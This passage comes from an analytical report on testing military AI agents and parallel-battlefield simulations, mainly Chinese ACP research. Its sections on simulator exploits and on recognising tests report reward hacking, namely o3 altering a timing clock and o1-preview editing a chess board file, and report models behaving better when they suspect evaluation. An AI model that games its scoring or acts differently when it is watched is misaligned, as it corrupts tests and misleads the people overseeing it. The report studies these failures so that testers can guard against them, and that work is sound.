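This reply holds for some of the claims an army might want to test, but not others. An unvalidated model is enough to show that the software runs correctly, or that it beats particular opponents in particular scenarios, because those claims are about the program and the simulation. It can also reveal that an agent's performance collapses when it loses half its messages, or that the agent will shell a hospital if given a reason to, but it can't establish that the agent never does such things. It provides no evidence that a decision aid improves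 officers' decisions unless officers take part, and little evidence of how any system will perform in a real war.

The reply therefore supports rejecting a system more strongly than approving one. A tester who finds a failure can check whether it depends on something unrealistic in the model, but has no way to study failures that the model could not produce. If every version of the model assumes that supplies arrive on time, varying 40 factors will not reveal failures caused by late supplies.

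### Winning through the simulator's errors

Errors in a simulation do more damage when the system under test can learn. Artillery in the Ardennes model is almost indestructible, which a human planner might never notice but a learning agent would probably learn to exploit over 200,000 battles. The agent would sometimes leave its guns in the front line by chance, and because they survived and killed more of the enemy there, it would do so more often. It would then win simulated battles with a deployment that would lose the guns on the first day of a real breakthrough.

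Training rewards whatever raises the agent's score, whether it is a sound tactic or a trick that exploits an error in the code. If a simulator is too harsh in some places and too generous in others, the agent will learn to favour the generous ones. The score after training therefore tends to overstate real performance, even when the simulator's errors balance out on average. Checking the simulator before training can miss this, because the agent may steer the battle into conditions that no historical campaign contained.

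Language-model agents can find such flaws without long training. METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had tampered with or exploited the scoring in 39 of 128 attempts at a set of research tasks. When asked to make a program run faster, it altered the clock that measured the speed. Such behaviour occurred in only 8 of 1,087 attempts at a larger set of software tasks. The model could see how the scoring worked in the research tasks, and METR suggests this as a reason for the difference.

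In early 2025, Palisade Research, another American group, described a case closer to a wargame. It asked reasoning models to beat a powerful chess program, and OpenAI's o1-preview sometimes gave itself a winning position by editing the file that recorded where the pieces were. In a military test, an agent with access to the simulation's files might similarly change the positions of enemy tanks instead of fighting them. Testers can prevent this by running the simulation on a separate server that accepts only legal orders. This would not stop an agent from exploiting indestructible artillery, because sending guns into the front line is a legal order.

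Finding the second kind of exploit takes judgement. Xue and colleagues complain that researchers often dismiss an experiment when its results contradict experience, and so miss discoveries. They have a point, because an agent that wins in a strange way may have found a good new tactic, but it may equally have found a bug. The tester should watch the replay, work out which rule made the move succeed, and look for evidence about that rule. If the move depends on guns surviving at close range, records from real breakthroughs can show whether they do.

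A useful second check is to run the frozen agent in a simulator built by a different team. Suppose the agent holds the river crossing in 80 of 100 battles in the simulator where it trained and in 45 of 100 in the other, while the ordinary planning rules hold the crossing in about 55 of 100 in both. Then the agent's advantage probably came from peculiarities of the first simulator. But if both teams copied the same faulty artillery table, the check would miss the error, because the agent could exploit it in both simulators.

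### Recognising the test

An agent may also behave well because it can tell that the war is simulated. The International AI Safety Report, an assessment by a large group of independent experts, stated in February 2026 that models were more commonly exploiting loopholes in evaluations and distinguishing tests from real use.

Joe Needham and colleagues measured this ability in a 2025 study, *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. They gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would give the test the higher rating 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people. Both did better when the transcripts showed an AI using tools to carry out a task, which is closer to commanding a battle than answering a question is.

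Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and that this affected their behaviour. The models broke rules covertly less often when the researchers made them more aware of being tested, and more often when the researchers made them less aware. Chupilkin's 2026 experiment found a similar effect, as adding one sentence about a test to the prompt made all 20 models less willing to start a war, but there the models did not have to recognise the test themselves.

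A wargame is easy to recognise because the sides are called Red and Blue, each has a round number of tanks, every message is grammatical, and nobody asks about routine matters such as fuel bills or leave. A language-model agent that notices this might refuse to strike a target near a hospital in all 3,000 test battles but behave differently when the messages come from a real headquarters. The usual statistics would put its rate of such strikes below 0.1 per cent, but that figure would apply only to battles the agent takes for tests. Conversely, an agent that recognises a game might take more risks because no one can get hurt.

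A language model is particularly likely to recognise a historical battle. Its training data probably includes accounts of Kursk which say that the Soviets expected the attack, so a good performance there may come from memory. Changing the names and the map helps, but the agent may still recognise the pattern of forces. It is also hard to find out afterwards what the agent relied on. *Computational Experiments Meet Large Language Model Based Agents* notes that outsiders can analyse a language model's decisions only from its inputs and outputs, and that it is difficult to judge how training data affected the model. Researchers have since developed ways to look inside models, but a model's own explanation of its decision may still leave out the real reason.

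Testers can measure how much it matters that an agent recognizes a simulation by running the same battle with two styles of report. One version uses the usual tidy reports, and the other uses reports with the format, errors and irrelevant chatter of recorded headquarters traffic. The forces, ground and random numbers stay the same. If the agent issues forbidden orders in 2 battles out of 1,000 in the first version and 15 out of 1,000 in the second, the army should plan for the higher rate. Equal rates would be reassuring only if the second version was convincing, so testers should also ask the agent, in separate runs, which version it thinks is real.

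## Updating the simulation from exercises and operations

A simulation that once matched a brigade may no longer match it after the brigade gets new radios and a new commander. Parallel execution, the ACP step in which the real and simulated systems are used to correct and guide each other, can correct this mismatch. *Parallel intelligence in three decades* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) allows one real system to have several artificial counterparts, so a brigade could run three simulations at once, each with a different assumption about the enemy.

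### One turn of the loop

Suppose the brigade practises its river crossing. Vehicle sensors and headquarters logs show that the first battalion took three hours to cross, while the simulation had predicted two. Analysts trace the delay to a queue on the approach road and correct the road in the simulation. They then simulate the next crossing several hundred times under different plans. The results favour opening a second road, with a forecast crossing time of 2 to 2½ hours. The commander opens the road, the brigade crosses again, and the analysts compare the actual time with the forecast.

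A busy staff could easily skip the last step. But without a written forecast, analysts who learn that the crossing took 2 hours 20 minutes may persuade themselves that the model would have predicted it.

Entering a battalion's current position changes only the starting point of the next run, whereas changing how fast battalions cross rivers alters the model and casts doubt on every earlier experiment that included a crossing.

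How quickly data must arrive depends on their use. Dong and colleagues want their parallel training system to include both tanks and weapons that fly at five times the speed of sound. In a tenth of a second, such a weapon travels about 170 metres, while a tank at 36 kilometres an hour moves one metre. That delay is harmless for the tank but ruins an attempt to intercept the missile. Planning advice can wait longer, but the data must arrive, the simulations run and the staff check the results before the decision is due. If these steps take 5, 10 and 15 minutes, the advice arrives after 30 minutes, too late to use against a column 20 minutes from the bridge.

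| What to measure | How quickly | What it corrects |
|---|---|---|
| Positions, fuel, ammunition and damage | Within a fraction of a second for shared live and simulated fire, within minutes for planning | The starting point of the next runs |
| When staff sent, received, read and carried out each order | Logged automatically, analysed after the exercise | Delays in the simulated chain of command |
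| What commanders knew, and which advice they rejected | At the moment of decision, before they learn the result | The simulated commanders |
| The enemy's moves and losses | On sighting, with a note of how certain the report is | The simulated opponent |
| Interventions by exercise directors | As they happen | Nothing, but analysts must not mistake them for results of the fighting |

Data must also mean the same thing in each system. A drone may report a stopped vehicle as destroyed. *Interoperability Model and Application of Military Training System* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes graded levels of interoperability between real and virtual equipment and discusses them using a drone reconnaissance case.

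Missing data are a subtler problem. In Dong and colleagues' scheme, when a real tank's data fail to arrive, the software extends a curve through its recent positions to estimate the next one. After a set number of missed updates, a virtual tank replaces it. The crew can ask to rejoin at a designated place, but if the fault is permanent, the virtual tank fights until the exercise ends. This keeps the exercise going for training, but an analyst who later checks the model against the exercise record will partly be comparing the model with itself, because a model generated the virtual tank's behaviour. The record should therefore mark every estimated position and replacement. Excluding these data still creates a bias, because radios fail most often under heavy jamming, where real data are most needed.

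### The 2025 testing architecture

*Dynamic Testing Architecture of Intelligent Unmanned Systems Based on Parallel Battlefields* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) proposes using this loop to test unmanned systems throughout their life cycles. It describes traditional test systems as inadequate for intelligent machines and recommends a "spiral" in which evaluation and upgrades alternate. Dong Zhiming and Guo Qisheng, who designed the parallel training system, also worked on this paper.

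The parallel battlefield combines a physical, a virtual and a cognitive battlefield. Presumably the physical battlefield is the test range with its real vehicles, and the virtual battlefield is a simulated copy of it. The cognitive battlefield would cover what people and software perceive, understand and decide. If a robotic scout drives past a hidden gun, the physical record shows its route, and the virtual copy can show whether the gun was visible from that route. Testers would still need a cognitive record to learn whether the software missed the gun or recognised it and misjudged the danger.

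The architecture has five parts:

- **Mapping between the virtual and physical battlefields.** Data from the range keep the copy accurate, and events in the copy affect the real vehicles.
- **Red-against-blue games and model optimisation.** The scout would fight a simulated enemy many times, and developers would use the results to improve the models. Testers would need to know whether an improvement was to the scout's software or to the simulation, because either can raise the score.
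- **Transfer from simulation to reality.** Software that learned to brake on simulated gravel may skid on real mud. Developers often vary friction and sensor noise widely during training, in the hope that real conditions fall somewhere within the range.
- **Human-machine collaboration and "cloud-end" control.** Central computers and the vehicles would share the work of control, so a tester should find out what the vehicles do when the link fails.
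- **Assessment on several dimensions, with confidence analysis.** This should establish how far to trust a result from the simulation. For example, if the scout succeeds in 90 per cent of simulated missions but in only 14 of 20 live ones, luck alone would produce a live result that bad about 1 per cent of the time. The simulation is then probably too easy.

One of the design's principles is to integrate testing with warfare, which would extend the loop from the test range to operations. This is attractive because war supplies data missing from exercises. It also means that software in service could keep changing after approval.

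Liu and colleagues report no working system or trial in their abstract. They write that key technologies "were demonstrated", but this probably translates *lunzheng*, which Chinese engineers use for arguing that a design is sound. They analyse the architecture's feasibility, recommend ways to implement it, and say it could serve as a reference for building a test system. All five parts are therefore best read as proposals. The method they published in 2026 for rating virtual forces could help with the games.

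### Rehearsals, live trials and extra runs

*Parallel Battlefield Test based on ACP Method*, an earlier framework, argues that performance tests and in-service assessments do not show how equipment would perform in battle. It proposes combining physical tests with computational ones, and covers the artificial system, the design of experiments and parallel execution. The abstract says the PLA already carries out such tests but reports no results from them. The framework concerns the effectiveness and suitability of equipment, while Liu and colleagues add the cognitive battlefield and the transfer of learned behaviour.

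*Parallel test method and system for whole life cycle* (2020), a patent from the Armor Academy of Chinese People's Liberation Army, is the most concrete of these schemes. It lists the faults of tests that use only live equipment. Such tests rarely recreate a real fight, so they yield poor data on damage and consumption. Supporting forces are hard to assemble, there are few opponents and environments, and nobody can check the test plan beforehand.

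In the patented method, testers first rehearse the plan in simulation. They then run the live test with virtual forces standing in for missing units, so that a real tank company might fight as part of a simulated battalion. Afterwards, they continue in simulation alone to enlarge the sample. The inventors say this produces a "real and credible" conclusion about combat effectiveness, but a patent does not have to include evidence for that claim.

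Enlarging the sample is the doubtful stage. Suppose the company succeeds in 26 of 40 live trials, or 65 per cent, and in 80 per cent of 4,000 simulated ones. Adding them together gives a success rate of almost exactly 80 per cent with a tiny margin of error, and the live trials hardly count. It would be sounder to rerun the 40 live trials in simulation and use the difference as a correction:

estimate = simulated rate in the 4,000 runs + (live rate − simulated rate in the 40 matched trials)

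If the simulated company succeeds in 32 of the matched trials, the correction is −15 percentage points and the estimate falls to 65 per cent. If the live and simulated results also differ in 8 of the 40 trials, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 52 to 78 per cent, compared with 50 to 80 per cent for the live trials alone. The 4,000 simulated runs then add about as much information as 11 more live trials, and they would add more if the live and simulated results matched in more of the 40 trials. The method assumes that the 40 live trials fairly represent the conditions that matter to the army.

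Wang and colleagues similarly claim that ACP in general can use experiments to turn "small data" from the real system into "big data", though the extra data contain no new observations of the enemy.

### Digital parallel battlefields

In July 2025 the journal *Air & Space Defense* published three papers on digital parallel battlefields. *Research on Construction Method of Digital-Intelligent Parallel Battlefield for Air Defense* comes closest to reporting a finished system. In it, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) at the Air Force Engineering University in Xi'an say they have developed a parallel battlefield for air and missile defence that links live and simulated forces. The simulated units act on both rules and data. "Multi-branch" runs start from one situation and follow several possible continuations. For example, an air raid might keep its course in one branch and split in two in another,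 and the staff can look for a plan that works in both.

The Xi'an team conclude that the system gives robust support to equipment tests, combat experiments, training and command decisions. Their abstract is evidence that they built a system, but it contains no figures for accuracy or speed and does not compare any forecast with an outcome, so it does not show that the system's advice is good.

Qian, Wang and Lu (2025), researchers at an aerospace institute in Shanghai, complain in *Thoughts and Explorations on the Construction of Digital Parallel Battlefield* that institutions build their systems separately, find them hard to share and pay too much for them. If three laboratories each model the same bridge separately, a correction that one makes after an exercise may never reach the other two. Sharing is harder still because technical standards arrive late, as Zhang and colleagues found.

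Xiong and Li go furthest on updating, with a four-layer design for their digital-twin battlefield. But they present dynamic updating as one of the key technologies the concept requires, and their abstract describes an architecture but reports no trial.

### The best case for feedback

Supporters of parallel execution can argue that a model need not be right at the start if it is continually corrected against reality. *Toward parallel intelligence* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) describes a cycle of creating data, acquiring knowledge and refining the real system.

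A simple rule shows why this can work. After each exercise, analysts move the model's crossing time halfway towards the observed one:

new estimate = old estimate + ½ × (observed time − old estimate)

The analysts move the model's estimate only halfway toward each exercise result because part of any single result is luck. If the model starts with a crossing time of two hours and crossings really take three, the error shrinks from 60 minutes to 30, then 15, and is under 4 minutes after four exercises. The analysts can make this correction without knowing why the original figure was wrong.

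The best practical example comes from open-pit mining. *Autonomous mining through cooperative driving and operations enabled by parallel intelligence* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2024) describes driverless trucks at the Yimin mine in Inner Mongolia, where snow, fog and dust are common. Sensors on the trucks and roadsides send data to a virtual mine. New driving software must pass tests there before engineers install it, and the team also ran seven groups of field tests, which covered obstacles, rough roads and bad conditions, among others. The virtual mine can also run ahead of the real one, so if a virtual truck is about to hit a slope and roll over, the system stops its real counterpart.

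The virtual mine also generates scenes for training the trucks' vision software. The software scored 81 for recognising road edges, against 71 for the best of nine rival programs, and Chen and colleagues attribute this mainly to the generated data. They report that the system works around the clock about as efficiently as human operators, and that more than 30 mines have used the framework to extract over 30 million tons of minerals. They do not separate the effect of the feedback from that of good sensors and software, but their evidence is far stronger than any in the military papers.

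Road traffic is another favourable case. *From Concrete to Code*, a survey of AI in transport, describes work by Tian and colleagues in which an artificial traffic system tests signal plans on predicted traffic and sends the best ones to the real signals. This substantially reduced delays compared with signals that only react.

Trucks and traffic lights repeat the same tasks many times a day, so errors show up quickly, and nobody is trying to make them fail. Chen and colleagues limit one claim about the system's resilience to a "non-adversarial environment". Although ACP can use loose models for training, Wang and colleagues require highly accurate ones for controlling a real system, so even in their theory feedback does not make up for a poor model there.

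### Feedback against an enemy

Updating a simulation from exercises corrects only the errors that exercises reveal. If a brigade completes a crossing in three hours in peacetime but would need five under fire, each update moves the model's estimate closer to three. Forecasts for the next exercise improve and confidence in the model grows, but comparisons with exercises never reveal the two-hour error in its wartime estimate. Scripted events can distort the model more. After an update from Millennium Challenge 2002, a model might have simulated enemy air-defence crews as switching on their radars at times that help the attacker.

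An adapting enemy can also keep the model permanently out of date. Suppose the enemy learns something from each crossing and makes the next one 30 minutes slower. If the model's predicted crossing time starts an hour too low and each update removes half the error, the enemy's next improvement adds another 30 minutes and the error returns to an hour every time. Correcting the whole error at each update would reduce it to 30 minutes, but the model would then also adjust to chance variation between crossings. Analysts could forecast the trend instead, though an intelligent enemy might leave the bridge alone and attack the fuel depots.

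Xue and colleagues give land combat as an example of a system that has relatively few actors but is complex because each actor is so intelligent that the system behaves unpredictably. They also warn that learning and adaptation make causes harder to identify. If the crossing slows down, the model may be wrong, the enemy may have adapted, or the brigade may have changed its own habits, and analysts cannot determine which from a single travel time.

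The software's advice also changes the data that analysts later use to check it. Suppose the software forecasts an ambush at a ford, the commander takes another route and no ambush occurs. The advice may have saved a company, or the enemy may never have planned an ambush. If the headquarters always follows such warnings, it will never collect data on that ford.

A forecast can also make itself come true. Wang and colleagues include this effect in their theory as "Merton's laws", after the sociologist Robert Merton, who wrote about self-fulfilling prophecies. His best-known example was a sound bank that fails because people believe a rumour that it will. In parallel management, the forecast is supposed to influence the real system. But if the software predicts a three-hour crossing and the staff allot three hours because of it, battalions that could have crossed in two may take three, which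 would make the model look accurate.

In *Preliminary exploration of test data analysis technology for intelligent system*, Jin and Bao (2026) propose using language models and causal inference, a set of methods for separating causes from coincidences, to analyse test data from military AI. Causal inference needs some variation in commanders' decisions. If every commander follows every recommendation, analysts cannot tell what would have happened otherwise. In exercises, where mistakes do less harm, directors could choose at random between two plans that the software rates nearly equal. Analysts would then see the results of both kinds of plan under similar conditions.

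Retraining the command agent produces a different agent from the one that passed evaluation. Suppose the old version won 120 of 200 recorded battles and the new one wins 132. The new version may have won 30 battles that the old one lost, and lost 18 that the old one won. If all 18 took place at night, a commander who had learned to rely on the agent at night is worse off, despite the higher average. The old version's record of committing no forbidden acts also does not show that the new version will avoid them.

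### Forecasts, held-back data and retests

An evaluator can limit these problems by setting rules before the next exercise. Analysts should record each forecast in advance, with the versions of the model and the agent, the latest data used, and a range instead of a single number. They should also forecast what will happen if the commander rejects the advice. Someone outside the development team should hold the record. The simulation's forecasts should be compared with a simple guess, such as that the next crossing will take as long as the last one, because a simulation that is no more accurate than that guess adds little to the forecast.

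Developers must keep some exercise data out of the tuning to check the model. Holding back whole exercises is best, because two hours of the same crossing share the same troops, weather and river. With six exercises on record, developers might tune the model on four and have an independent team check it on the other two. Once the developers adjust the model in response to those results, the two exercises can no longer provide an independent check.

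An army that runs few exercises will be reluctant to set any aside for testing the simulation. It can instead use the simulation to forecast each new exercise, score the forecast, and only then give the data to the developers, so that every exercise is used for both testing and updating.

No known public Chinese document on these systems sets out which updates require a new test. A reasonable scheme would match the retest to the change:

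| What changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A unit's current position or fuel | Nothing, because the model and agent are the same |
| A physical value, such as the time to cross a bridge | Every scored battle that the value could affect |
| The simulated enemy's tactics | The games against that enemy, with the agent unchanged |
| The agent's training, prompt or language model | The full test, including the search for forbidden acts |
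| How a decision aid words or displays its advice | The trials with officers |

Failed forecasts should also trigger a retest, even if nobody has changed the software. Suppose the analysts give ranges that should contain the outcome 90 per cent of the time. If the model is sound and the forecasts are independent, a set of ten will include at least three misses about 7 per cent of the time, and at least four about 1 per cent of the time. If the model has deteriorated so that its ranges contain the outcome only 60 per cent of the time, a threshold of three misses will trigger a retest in about 83 per cent of cases, and a threshold of four in about 62 per cent. An army that is more worried about using a bad model than running an unnecessary test should choose three.

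The army must also decide whether headquarters can keep using the command system during a retest. If the retest is for a new version from the developers, headquarters can keep using the old one. If a new enemy jammer prompted the retest, the existing test results no longer cover the conditions the system faces, and officers may have to plan without it until the retest is complete.
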